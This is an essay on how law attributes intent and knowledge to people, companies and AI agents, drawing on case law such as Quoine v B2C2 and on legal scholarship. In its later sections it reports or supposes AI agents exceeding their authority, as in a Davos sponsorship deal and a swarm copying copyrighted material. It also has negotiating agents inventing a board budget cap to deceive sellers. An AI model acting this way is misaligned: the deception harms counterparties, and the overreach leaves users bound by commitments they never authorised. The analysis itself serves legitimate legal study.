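Brain scans might help separate knowledge from recklessness where people have trouble doing so. In 2017 Vilares and colleagues scanned the brains of 40 volunteers who were deciding whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. Sometimes the volunteers knew that the suitcase held contraband, and sometimes they knew only that it might. A computer program used the scans to identify, with high accuracy, which situation a volunteer was in. Its success depended on the size of the risk and on how much information the volunteers had about it.

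The study is evidence that the two states can differ in the brain as well as in law, but it does not show that a scan can reveal a defendant's past mental state. The scanner recorded the volunteers while they made the decision, and the researchers knew the right answers because they had set up the choices. If Delilah Diaz had been scanned after her arrest, she would already have known that her car contained methamphetamine, whatever she had known at the border. The method would also need to work on people who had not agreed to take part, in situations much more complicated than a choice about an imaginary suitcase.

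### Attributing mental states to machines

People are willing to say that a machine has a guilty mind. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer gave 513 participants a story in which a human, a group such as a company, or an AI-controlled robot knowingly runs a risk of serious harm. Participants judged all three similarly reckless, and their judgements of blame were also fairly close. Participants could also say that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a figurative sense, but they were generally unwilling to do so.

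The one odd difference was that participants blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it did not, the reverse of the usual effect of a bad outcome. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone has been hurt, people sense that blaming a robot might let the responsible humans escape blame. Their related experiment, with 347 participants, gives some reason for that worry. It involved an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system's abilities, the more readily participants called it reckless, and some of the blame appeared to shift from its user to the system.

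These results only describe how people make judgements about machines. The story presented the robot as aware of the risk, so participants did not have to work out whether a real system represented that risk at all. A jury that found an AI agent reckless might use the word consistently and still be wrong about how the agent chose its action.

### Trials without an answer key

In the sorting studies, the researchers wrote the correct answer into each story, so they could mark responses right or wrong. If jurors decide that a courier knew about the drugs, there is normally no record of what he was thinking to check their verdict against. Diaz's later admission is an exception, though even a confession can be false. The studies therefore measure how well people sort descriptions and how consistently they apply definitions, but not the error rate of real findings of intent or knowledge.

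Known wrongful convictions reveal some of the mistakes trials make. Simon (2012), in *The Limited Effectiveness of Legal Mechanisms*, notes that Americans generally trust trials to separate the guilty from the innocent, and that the growing number of known false convictions has undermined this trust. But DNA evidence usually corrects mistakes about who committed a crime, not about what the culprit was thinking, so mistakes about mental states could be common even if few come to light.

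Researchers could come closer to measuring how accurate jurors are by combining the two kinds of experiment. They could give volunteers a suitcase task, record exactly what each one knew, and ask mock jurors to infer it from the volunteers' behaviour and their answers under questioning. Some volunteers could have a reason to lie. The jurors' task would then resemble a trial, and the researchers could check their judgments against the record.

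Defenders of juries can fairly object that the studies leave out much of what happens in a trial. As Ginther et al. acknowledge, their participants worked alone on very short stories, whereas jurors discuss the case together after hearing far more evidence and argument from both sides. A defence lawyer can explain at length why suspecting something doesn't amount to knowing it. Jurors also don't usually set the sentence, so their readiness to punish knowing and reckless harm equally matters only if it affects their verdict.

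Whether discussion helps depends partly on how accurate the jurors are beforehand. Suppose twelve people must choose between knowledge and recklessness, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. At least seven will choose correctly about 67% of the time, and at least seven will choose wrongly about 16% of the time. If each has a 40% chance of being right, those figures are reversed, and a majority is right less often than a single juror. In the sorting studies, accuracy for recklessness was above or below 50% depending on the wording. Jurors can also change each other's minds, and one who has read the definition carefully may persuade the other eleven.

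Fuller evidence should help too, but not all of it is relevant to what the defendant knew. A trial lasting weeks may include a text message that proves a courier looked in the bag, along with photographs of the victims and a good deal of evidence about the courier's character.

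## How courts attribute intent to companies and computer programs

Courts sometimes have to decide what a company intended or what the user of a trading program knew. This is harder than deciding what one person, such as a courier, knew, because a company acts through hundreds or thousands of people, and a trading program may make a contract without anyone knowing at the time. Courts can't avoid the question of a company's intent, because the law treats a company as a legal person that can own property, make contracts, sue and be fined.

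### One employee's intent

The courts' simplest method is to find a guilty employee and treat that person's state of mind as the company's. The US Supreme Court established this method in federal criminal law in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909).

For most of 1904, the railroad's published price for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its general traffic manager and his assistant, Fred Pomeroy, agreed by letter that a Detroit dealer, Edgar & Son, should pay only 18 cents. They wanted to keep Edgar from shipping its sugar by water and to help it compete with other dealers. The railroad collected the full price and later paid back five cents per 100 pounds. The Elkins Act of 1903 made such rebates a crime and made railroad companies responsible for what their agents did within the scope of their employment. The trial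 court fined Pomeroy $1,000 and the company $18,000 on each of six counts.

The company objected that neither its directors nor its shareholders had authorised a crime, and that the fine would fall on innocent shareholders. Blackstone's old view that a corporation could not commit a crime supported the company. Justice Day replied that civil courts already made companies pay for wrongs their employees committed on the job, even against express orders, and that he was going "only a step farther". The railroad had authorised the two managers to set rates, so it had to answer for their "knowledge and purposes" when they set an illegal one. His reasons were mainly practical. The company profited from the rebates, and the laws against them had not worked while only individuals could be punished.

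The evidence of intent was the kind prosecutors use against any defendant. One letter was headed "private and confidential". The railroad's side paid the rebates by bank draft instead of direct check, the original claims had been destroyed, and an account book had disappeared. The trial judge told the jurors that they could infer a guilty intention from this secrecy but did not have to. *Sandstrom* later required that jurors have this choice.

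Federal courts still use this rule, and generally also require that the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. The rule applies even to employees far below senior management. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld an antitrust conviction of Hilton Hotels even though the purchasing agent responsible had disobeyed his instructions.

### A senior manager's intent

English judges were much more selective about whose mind counted as the company's. Under the identification doctrine, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains, a company was guilty only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but put out only full-price packets, and its manager had failed to notice. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was not Tesco's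 directing mind, so Tesco could blame him as "another person" and escape conviction.

The doctrine favoured large companies, because a bank's directors may never hear of the transaction in question. The owner of a small building firm makes most of its decisions himself, so his guilt counts as the firm's. In 2018 a High Court judge accepted that even the chief executive of Barclays was not its directing mind for a deal on which the board had kept the final say.

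Parliament has now replaced this test in practice. Since 26 December 2023, a company has been guilty of certain economic crimes if a "senior manager" commits them while acting within the authority he has or appears to have. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that the Act applies the same approach to every offence. The relevant provision, section 250, came into force on 29 June 2026. According to Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, "senior manager" covers anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how to manage the organisation's activities, or in actually managing them. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that a person's real influence matters more than his job title, and that a company can be liable even when it is the victim of its own manager's crime. Good compliance procedures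 are no defence (Hargreaves, *Section 250*, 2026).

Section 250 makes it easier to find someone whose state of mind counts as the company's. But prosecutors must still show that one senior manager committed the whole offence, including its mental element. The section does not help prosecutors if the knowledge required for the offence was divided among several managers.

### Adding up what employees know

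American prosecutors have had more success combining what individual employees knew to prove what a company knew. Federal law requires a bank to report any cash transaction above $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, went to a Boston branch of the Bank of New England 31 times with two to four checks, each for less than $10,000. Each time, he handed all the checks to one teller and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after a grand jury had subpoenaed it.

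To convict the bank, the jury had to find that the bank knew of its duty to report and wilfully failed to do so. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough, as well as two head tellers accused of helping the bank break the law.

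The bank argued on appeal that this instruction let the jury convict it for having poor internal communications. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), Judge Bownes called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". He reasoned that large companies divide their work and information into compartments, and that they should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee had put that information together.

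Suppose a buyer at a chemical plant knows that certain drums contain a banned solvent. The night foreman thinks they hold rinse water, and he knows that his crew empties them into the river. Under that reasoning, the company "knows" that it is putting a banned solvent into the river, although nobody there has ever had that thought. Either man might have stopped the dumping if he had heard what the other knew. The company could have connected these facts, and a company that fails to connect its own information is usually negligent. But convicting it of knowingly dumping the solvent would attribute to it a state of mind that nobody had.

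Bownes was right that companies could exploit a rule against combining employees' knowledge by keeping their employees apart. But if managers do that deliberately, a court can often treat it as wilful blindness, which doesn't require combining what different employees knew.

The case depended less on combining different employees' mental states than its reputation suggests. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and had once chosen not to report him because he was "a good customer". The jury acquitted Murphy, so it may not have believed this, but on that evidence one employee had the entire guilty state of mind. The trial judge also didn't let the jurors combine several employees' partial intent. To find that the bank acted wilfully, they had to conclude either that one employee had wilfully failed to report or that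 the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

The second route does not require a guilty individual, and a good deal of evidence supported it. A memo, the branch manual and the back of the reporting form contained instructions for staff to add a customer's transactions together. Employees guessed that McDonough was a bookmaker. When investigators told the bank in August 1984 that his withdrawals were reportable, the bank still had time to report the 31 July withdrawal but did not.

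Later courts have mostly confined the doctrine to knowledge, and some have refused to use it even for that:

- In *Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1996), the federal appeal court in Washington, D.C. held that several employees' careless handling of a shipment of carpets, which got soaked in the rain, did not add up to wilful misconduct by the airline.
- In a 2004 securities fraud case, *Southland v. INSpire*, the Fifth Circuit looked for the necessary state of mind in the particular officials who made or approved a false statement, not in the staff as a whole.
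- In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the Washington court threw out a verdict against a government contractor because the instructions let jurors piece together innocent scraps of knowledge. It added that a contractor whose structure kept it from learning the truth might still have acted in deliberate ignorance or with reckless disregard.

English courts never accepted that several people's failings could be combined into one corporate fault. Judges refused to combine them after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its bow doors open in 1987 and 193 people died. The manslaughter case against the ferry company collapsed because prosecutors could not prove the offence against anyone senior enough.

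### Intentions in a company's systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that a company shows what it intends through the systems, policies and practices it adopts and operates. Under this theory, which she calls systems intentionality, a court would look at how a system works in practice, even if that differs from the company's code of conduct, and ask what someone who set it up and kept it running must have been trying to do and must have known. Bant attributes the intention directly to the company, so no individual needs to have held it.

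The theory got its most important test in a case about Captain Cook College, an Australian training business. The government paid each student's fees to the college and recorded them as a loan to the student. The college had two controls that caught students who were unsuited to the course or whom recruiters had signed up without their understanding. It phoned to check each enrolment, and before the debt fell due, it withdrew students who had shown no sign of studying. The college removed both controls to bring in more money. According to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery, it claimed and kept about $54 million for unwitting or unsuitable students.

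The regulator sued under a statute against unconscionable conduct in trade. In August 2024 Australia's highest court, the High Court, unanimously dismissed the college's appeal in *Productivity Partners v ACCC*. Bant's theory applies easily here because, whatever each recruiter and clerk believed, the college had removed the parts of its system that protected students and cost it revenue, and had kept collecting the money.

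Bant (2024) wrote in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* that the High Court had found that companies think and act directly through their systems. Her entry in the University of Western Australia's research repository is more exact, recording that two judges, Gordon and Edelman, writing separately, cited her model and decided the questions of corporate intention and knowledge consistently with it. In an email to other legal scholars that week, *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* (Bant, 2024), she said that their reasoning arguably applied across civil and criminal law.

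Only two judges, short of a majority, supported the theory, so it has influential support in Australia but is not settled law there. At least one person also knew what was happening in this case, as the courts held the college's chief executive, Wills, personally liable for being knowingly concerned in its conduct. The theory is related to a rule in Australia's federal Criminal Code, which has long let prosecutors prove a company's intention or knowledge partly from a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence.

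The theory works best where the company has changed its system, because the change shows what the company was willing to give up and what it wanted in return. It is weaker where a system merely has bad results. For example, a bonus scheme may lead sales staff to lie to customers although nobody designed it to. If the company sees the complaints and keeps the scheme, that is good evidence that it knew about the lying. But, as in *Feeney*, it may have kept the scheme in spite of the lying, not because of it.

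Some of a company's systems are now software, and Bant's model treats a program as evidence about the organisation that runs it. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, she applies the model to Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated income averaging to demand money from welfare recipients who often did not owe it. Ministers and senior officials pleaded ignorance and error, but Bant argues that the scheme as a whole suggests a culpable organisational state of mind that goes well beyond their individual mistakes.

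### Thirteen trades at midnight

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) asked a narrower question, which was what a company knew when its program made a contract. Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies, and B2C2 traded there using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written. The trades came about in four steps:

1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program made about 98% of the market-making trades on Quoine's exchange, meaning trades from standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. Without outside prices it stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin.
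2. By 19 April few orders were left. The exchange used the open orders to value the positions of people trading with borrowed ether, and it now calculated that two of them, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, might be unable to repay. It automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available.
3. B2C2's program normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. When it found too few, it fell back on a "deep price" that Boonen had written into it, 10 bitcoin for one ether.
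4. B2C2's offers became the cheapest ones left, and the exchange matched them with the forced purchases.

B2C2 sold 309 ether in 13 trades at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, when the going rate was about 0.04. It received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for ether that would normally have fetched about 12. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin to pay with. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms said that a filled order was "irreversible", and B2C2 sued.

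Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A court can sometimes undo a contract if one party was mistaken about a basic term and the other knew it. At common law the other party must actually have known, and wilful blindness counts as knowledge. Under the more flexible rules called equity, it is enough that a reasonable person in that position would have known (constructive knowledge), but the other party must also have behaved unconscionably. Under either test, the judges had to decide what B2C2 knew about the trades, even though nobody there was watching them.

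Quoine wanted the judges to imagine that the traders had met on the floor of an exchange that night. Chief Justice Menon, writing for four of the five judges, called this "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to let their programs make contracts without them. He looked instead to the programmer's intention. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and it could not develop responses of its own. The judges could therefore trace the price it quoted back to the person who had decided that it should quote that price, and ask why. The trial judge had contrasted trading software with a kitchen blender, where the relevant intention is that of whoever puts in the ingredients and switches it on. He thought that switching on trading software explains little about what it does, because the programmer made it behave that way.

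The majority considered what Boonen knew from the day he wrote the code until the contracts were made, and also what anyone running the program knew. If only knowledge at the time of programming counted, a trader could learn that his program was about to profit from somebody's mistake, leave it running, and truthfully say that he hadn't known about the mistake when he wrote the program.

The test was whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of this. Boonen's conduct clearly fell outside this test. The trial judge had found that he put in the deep price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had already lowered it from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He thought such a trade unlikely and had never considered what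 might happen to people trading with borrowed ether. Menon wrote that Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to have known of the mistake.

At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority held that the email came too late to show what he knew at the time of the trades. They also thought that someone who had planned to exploit such a breakdown would have been unlikely to report it. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. It would have won even without these findings on the common-law defence, because the majority held that Pulsar and Tomita had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contracts.

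Judge Mance, dissenting, thought the email was the most revealing document in the case. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known what was happening that night. The obvious answer was that the trades were a mistake, and B2C2 said so itself as soon as a person looked at them. Mance objected that the majority's test required a programmer either to predict one particular accident or to believe that every possible trade at his price must be a mistake. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have used equity to let Quoine undo the contracts, partly because nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

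Menon answered that the parties could have bargained for a right to review unusual trades but had not. That is a fair reason for holding professional traders to their bargain, but Mance had the stronger argument about the test. Read literally, the majority's words "only ever" would protect a programmer who sets an absurd price expecting nineteen out of twenty acceptances to be mistakes. The judges were also considering different kinds of fault, since the majority asked whether Boonen had set a trap and Mance asked whether B2C2 could decently keep the money once it saw what had happened.

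### When nobody wrote the rule

In *Quoine*, the word "deterministic" covers both that the program always gives the same output for the same input and that a person chose that output. Boonen's program and Coscia's had both properties, but a program can have the first without the second. A neural network, a program that learns its behaviour by adjusting millions or billions of numbers during training, can be repeatable if its user fixes those numbers and switches off any random choices. But nobody has decided what it will do in each situation, and often nobody knows until it acts.

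The majority's reasoning depends on the second property. Suppose a trading agent trained by trial and error in a simulated market also asks for 10 bitcoin per ether whenever the order book empties. Its developer may be able to say only that this behaviour made money in the simulation. A court working backwards from the price would find the goal she set, the data she used and the tests she ran or skipped. These may show that she was careless or that she wanted an agent that would exploit breakdowns. But they may include no decision about that price, and then the question of why she chose it has no answer.

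The majority's longer period is more useful for AI agents. If the firm running the agent sees from its records that the agent profits whenever the exchange malfunctions, and keeps it running for that reason, a court can rely on what the firm knew before the next trade. Mance's test requires even less evidence, because a judge can ask what a reasonable trader would have made of the trades without knowing how the agent arrived at its price. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own", but the appeal judges did not need to pursue the question. Several proposals address whose intent should count when an AI agent causes harm.

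All of these methods lead to a legal person that can be held responsible for the conduct, such as a railroad, a bank, a college or a trading firm. Most start from what a human knew or wanted, but Bant's starts from the organisation's systems and Mance's from an imagined trader. None of the courts found a mental state in the software or had to decide whether software could have one.

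## Whose intent should count when an AI agent causes harm

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access to the event, but not to commit him to a major payment.

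The lawyer Yavar Bathaee described the general difficulty in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). Courts usually establish intent by looking for the reason behind an act, and often establish fault by asking what someone could have foreseen. Both questions can be hard to answer when a system has learned its own way of reaching a goal. Its developer may not have chosen the method, its user may not have known about it, and both may be unable to work out afterwards why the system adopted it.

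Bathaee opposed strict liability for AI systems, partly because he thought it would drive out small firms. He proposed a sliding scale instead. Courts would apply the ordinary tests of intent and causation when a person supervises a system whose workings are transparent. They would require less proof of intent and causation when there is less supervision and transparency.

### A budget limit nobody set

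Suppose a chain of dental clinics tells an agent to buy scheduling software on the best terms it can get, and lets it spend up to $200,000. The seller asks for $150,000. The agent replies that the chain's board has capped the purchase at $120,000, though the board has never discussed a cap. The seller comes down to $120,000, the purchasing manager signs without reading the messages, and six months later the seller learns that there was no such cap. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* reports experiments in which negotiating agents invented budget ceilings like this one, which nothing in their instructions had suggested.

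For some purposes nobody's intent matters. American contract law generally lets a seller cancel a contract if a material false statement by the buyer induced it, even if the buyer made the statement innocently. To win damages for fraud, however, the seller has to prove that someone knew the statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and meant him to rely on it. Courts tolerate a good deal of bluffing about what a buyer is willing to pay, but they treat a claim that a board has made a decision differently because it is a statement of fact.

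If a human negotiator had told this lie, the seller would have an easy case. The negotiator would have committed fraud, and her employer would be liable for fraud she committed on the job. But an AI agent wrote the lie, and neither the manager nor the developer knew about it. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so there is no employee whose fraud the chain is liable for. Under Bathaee's scale, a court would require less proof of intent because the manager let an opaque system negotiate alone. If she had approved each message, the court could ask what she knew.

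### Objective standards for the people in charge

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that present AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a rule requiring intention could shield whoever uses the programs from liability. The law already deals with other entities that lack a single human intention, either by ascribing an intention to them or by holding them to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. For AI, Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards rather than look for an intention, and in practice those standards would bind the people and companies who design and deploy it.

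They also answer the worry that this removes a protection. Many mental-state requirements exist to let people act without fear of the law. An American public official who sues for defamation, for example, must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because the Supreme Court feared that critics would otherwise keep quiet. A chatbot has no freedom of speech to lose, so if it falsely reports that a senator took a bribe, there is no reason to protect it as the law protects a journalist.

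This argument is more persuasive about the chatbot than about the people who build and use it. A developer can fear liability and may respond by blocking all discussion of senators, which would leave users with less to read. So mental-state rules protect some human liberty even when a program produces the words.

In the dental chain's case, an objective standard replaces the question of who lied with questions that are easier to answer. Did the manager tell the agent to state only facts from the files she gave it? Did anyone review a sample of its messages? Did the developer test it in mock negotiations and check its claims? A judge can answer all of these without knowing how the agent arrived at $120,000.

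But everyone may have been careful, and then the seller would recover no damages for a lie that would have made the chain liable if a human employee had told it, however well the chain had trained her. Ayres and Balkin say that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. That seems right, but it requires more than reasonable care. For the chain to be no better off than with a human negotiator, it must pay for the false cap even when it took every sensible precaution.

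### Treating conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay reach that result with a different argument. They say that courts use legal intent to decide which promises are binding, who deserves blame and which risks call for stricter duties, and that it was never simply a report of what is in someone's mind. One of their examples is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The Virginia court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably looked serious. On this view, a judge asks whether the law should treat a program's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and need not decide whether the program can really intend anything. Gervais and Nay offer five factors to guide that judgment.

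| Factor | Why it counts, according to Gervais and Nay | The invented budget limit |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The further a system's strategy goes beyond its instructions, the less it resembles a mechanical extension of them | Strong, since nobody suggested a cap |
| Goal persistence | Courts infer purpose when someone adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing the same end | Strong if the agent tried honest arguments first and turned to the cap when they failed |
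| Inducement of reliance | People who design a system to win trust can expect others to rely on it | Strong if the chain presented the agent as its negotiator |
| Opacity | If nobody can reconstruct a decision, requiring proof of a specific human intent lets everyone escape | Depends on what the logs show |
| Deployment context | Risky fields and vulnerable users justify a lower threshold | Weak, since two businesses were haggling over software |

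A system could satisfy these factors for a tort claim and fail them for a criminal charge, which Gervais and Nay regard as an advantage. However, the list mixes evidence that conduct was purposeful (autonomy and persistence) with reasons for making somebody pay whether or not it was (opacity and context). If no one can explain the false cap, that may be a good reason to put the burden of proof on the chain, but it does not make the cap more likely to have been a deliberate lie. Gervais and Nay also do not assign weights to the factors, so two judges could apply the list honestly to the dental chain and disagree.

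Gervais and Nay treat the conduct as intentional, then attribute it to human principals, the people or firms on whose behalf the system acts. One reason is that a principal who delegates discretion normally takes the risk of how the agent uses it. American statutes already recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" when no human reviews the deal. Another reason is that a court cannot meaningfully fine a program, forbid it to do something or make it compensate anyone, and its developer or deployer will bear any costs anyway. Making AI systems legal persons would also add assumptions about rights and duties that are unnecessary for the seller's claim, and would let the humans in control shift blame to the system.

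Gervais and Nay compare liability for AI agents with the law on animals. The keeper of a dog known to be dangerous is liable for its bites, and the court doesn't have to decide what the dog intended. People engineer AI systems, unlike dogs, so a court can trace the systems' conduct to design choices. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility among developers, who set the objectives and training data; deployers, who choose the setting and safeguards; integrators, who build a system into a firm's procedures; and users, who decide whether to rely on it.

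This fills the gap that the restatement left for the seller. A court would treat the false cap as an intentional misrepresentation and attribute it to the chain, just as it would a human negotiator's lie.

In criminal law Gervais and Nay are more cautious. They would not treat a person as having intended what only the agent did, and would ask instead whether someone deployed it in conscious disregard of a known risk. As evidence accumulates that agents bluff in negotiations, deployers will find it harder to claim they didn't know. But published evidence proves awareness only if the defendant had read it or otherwise heard of the problem. Gervais and Nay also suggest that failing to stress-test an opaque system in a high-risk setting may support a finding of wilful blindness. That goes too far in most cases, because *Global-Tech* requires deliberate avoidance, and a manager may never have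 thought of running a test.

### The agent's design as evidence of human fault

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also want to hold the people behind the machine responsible, but they treat the machine as evidence. They worry that an agent's autonomy shields those people from liability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches a swarm of other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can say that his request was lawful and general, the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses, and nobody can sue the agents.

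Mukherjee and Chang propose that a court examine three observable features of an AI system after it causes harm. The court would use the system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. It would then place these findings on a graph of the people, companies and programs involved, trace how each contributed to the harm, and divide the fault among developers, deployers and users. They call this approach a "permeable legal fiction" because the court looks through the machine's apparent agency to the human choices that shaped it.

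One of their precedents is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master could give a slave to manage, even though the slave was not a legal person. The master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, but only up to the value of the fund for those the slave made in managing it. A similar rule would limit the dental chain's liability to the $200,000 it entrusted to the agent.

In the chain's case, a court would start with what the developer had rewarded. If training scored the agent only on the price it obtained and never penalised a false statement, that would be evidence that the developer wanted savings and cared little how the agent got them. The court might also find records that the agent had compared several replies and rated the cap as the most likely to lower the price. It would also ask whether the product checked the agent's claims against the facts its client had supplied.

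The missing check is the best of this evidence, because people decide which safeguards to include. The agent's prediction is much weaker, because it shows that the program represented the seller as likely to give way, but not that anyone at the developer foresaw a lie about the board, which is the gap Bathaee identified. Goal-directedness can even mislead. If the developer had penalised lying throughout training and the agent still invented a cap, the agent's apparent aim would be poor evidence of what the developer wanted.

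Mukherjee and Chang are right, though, that liability can otherwise fall on the person closest to the harm. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. They charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, so she was partly to blame, but she had not designed the system or decided to test it with one person on board.

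### Could the program itself be guilty?

The law professors Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch take the possibility that a machine could be guilty more seriously than the others. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they focus on cases where an AI system causes harm that would be criminal if a person had caused it, and where no human's fault explains the crime.

They think a coherent case can be made for convicting the system. The law already imputes employees' mental states to corporations, and strict liability offences require no mental state. A program might also satisfy a mental-state test directly, if the test defines intention by what it does. Like a person who intends a result, a program can look for ways to achieve it, notice whether they are working and change course if they are not.

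The agent that invented the cap comes fairly close. Its goal was a lower price, and it invented the cap to get one. Its instructions contained the true figure of $200,000, but it gave the seller a different one. On a functional reading, that looks like a purposeful and knowing misstatement. However, the *Model Penal Code* defines purpose as a "conscious object" and knowledge as awareness. A judge who reads those words literally would have to find that the program was conscious, and a negotiation log could not prove that.

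Abbott and Sarch think punishing AI might deter developers and owners, who would lose a valuable system, and might express the condemnation that victims want. But they conclude that it is not justified, because it would require radical legal change and have serious drawbacks, while modest extensions of the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would work better. This conclusion seems sound. The state can deter owners by fining them, and a regulator can have a dangerous agent withdrawn or retrained without a trial. Convicting the agent would also not compensate the seller, because the agent has no money.

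### A shield for the makers, or a trap?

The sharpest disagreement is over the effect of calling an AI agent's conduct "intentional". Ayres and Balkin fear that courts will look for the machine's intention, find none, and let its users escape liability. Gervais and Nay fear that if courts give the conduct no legal significance, each person involved will blame the system's autonomy and no one will be held responsible. They think calling the conduct intentional prevents this excuse.

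Saying that an AI agent intended harm could also help its developer escape liability. In tort law, a careless person often escapes liability if somebody else's deliberate and unforeseeable wrong comes between the carelessness and the harm. If a court said that the agent had intended to deceive the seller, the developer's lawyers would have an obvious argument that the agent was that somebody else. Gervais and Nay reply that, on their approach, responsibility passes straight through the program to a principal. That works only if judges and jurors always go on to hold the principal responsible. Stuart and Kneer's fertiliser experiment, in which some of the blame appeared to shift from the user to the AI system, suggests that some would not. It would be safer to attribute intent to an agent only under a rule that also specifies who has to pay.

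Ayres and Balkin's proposal is open to the objection that an objective standard ignores the difference between a lie and a mistake. Two dental chains could take identical precautions and still have agents that falsely tell sellers their limit is $120,000. One agent found the figure in an out-of-date planning document and mistook it for the current limit. The other had the correct figure but made up the cap because sellers tend to concede when told of one. If reasonable care is the only test, both sellers' claims must have the same outcome. The law treats human liars more harshly than people who misread a document, and courts may order liars to pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

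Ayres and Balkin could answer that the harsher treatment expresses blame, and that neither chain contains a human liar to blame. But the difference between the agents also matters to anyone deciding what to do next. Tidying the files would fix the first agent but not the second, which may invent something more damaging when more money is at stake. The objective standard can take some account of this difference, because a reasonable buyer will supervise an agent more closely if they know it makes up facts when doing so helps than if they know it sometimes misreads old documents. The difference then bears on risk rather than guilt. Somebody still has to discover which kind of agent it is, and the sellers can't tell from the message because both received the same one.

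Yao considers it futile to look for mental states in either the user's mind or the neural network, and would have courts read the interaction log to find where the agent departed from the task the user authorised. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility between the manager and the developer. If the log shows that the manager asked for good terms and the agent never mentioned a cap to her, she did not share in that part of the plan. But the departure would appear at the same line of the log whether the agent had lied or misread a file, so finding it would not show which had happened.

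The ordinary rules of intent also apply once a human finds out. If the manager had read the messages before signing, realised that there was no cap and said nothing, a court could treat the fraud as hers. Something like this happened in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief containing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them mainly because they had avoided checking the opinions and kept defending them after others questioned whether the cases existed, and he did not need to consider what ChatGPT had intended.

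### What the law provides in late 2026

California has banned the crudest excuse by statute. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not defend a civil suit by asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, added the section. According to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's purpose was to ensure accountability when AI causes harm. The ban was preventive, as the California Legislature's analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), noted that no court had yet tested such a defence.

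TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability. The final text partly answers this, because defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In the seller's case, the chain could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody would have expected a purchasing agent to invent a board decision. Defence lawyers will presumably learn to recast arguments about the agent's autonomy as arguments about foreseeability. The section only removes a defence, so a seller who sues for fraud must still prove that somebody knew the cap was false or did not care whether it was. Yao observes that the section also does not settle how to divide responsibility between users and developers.

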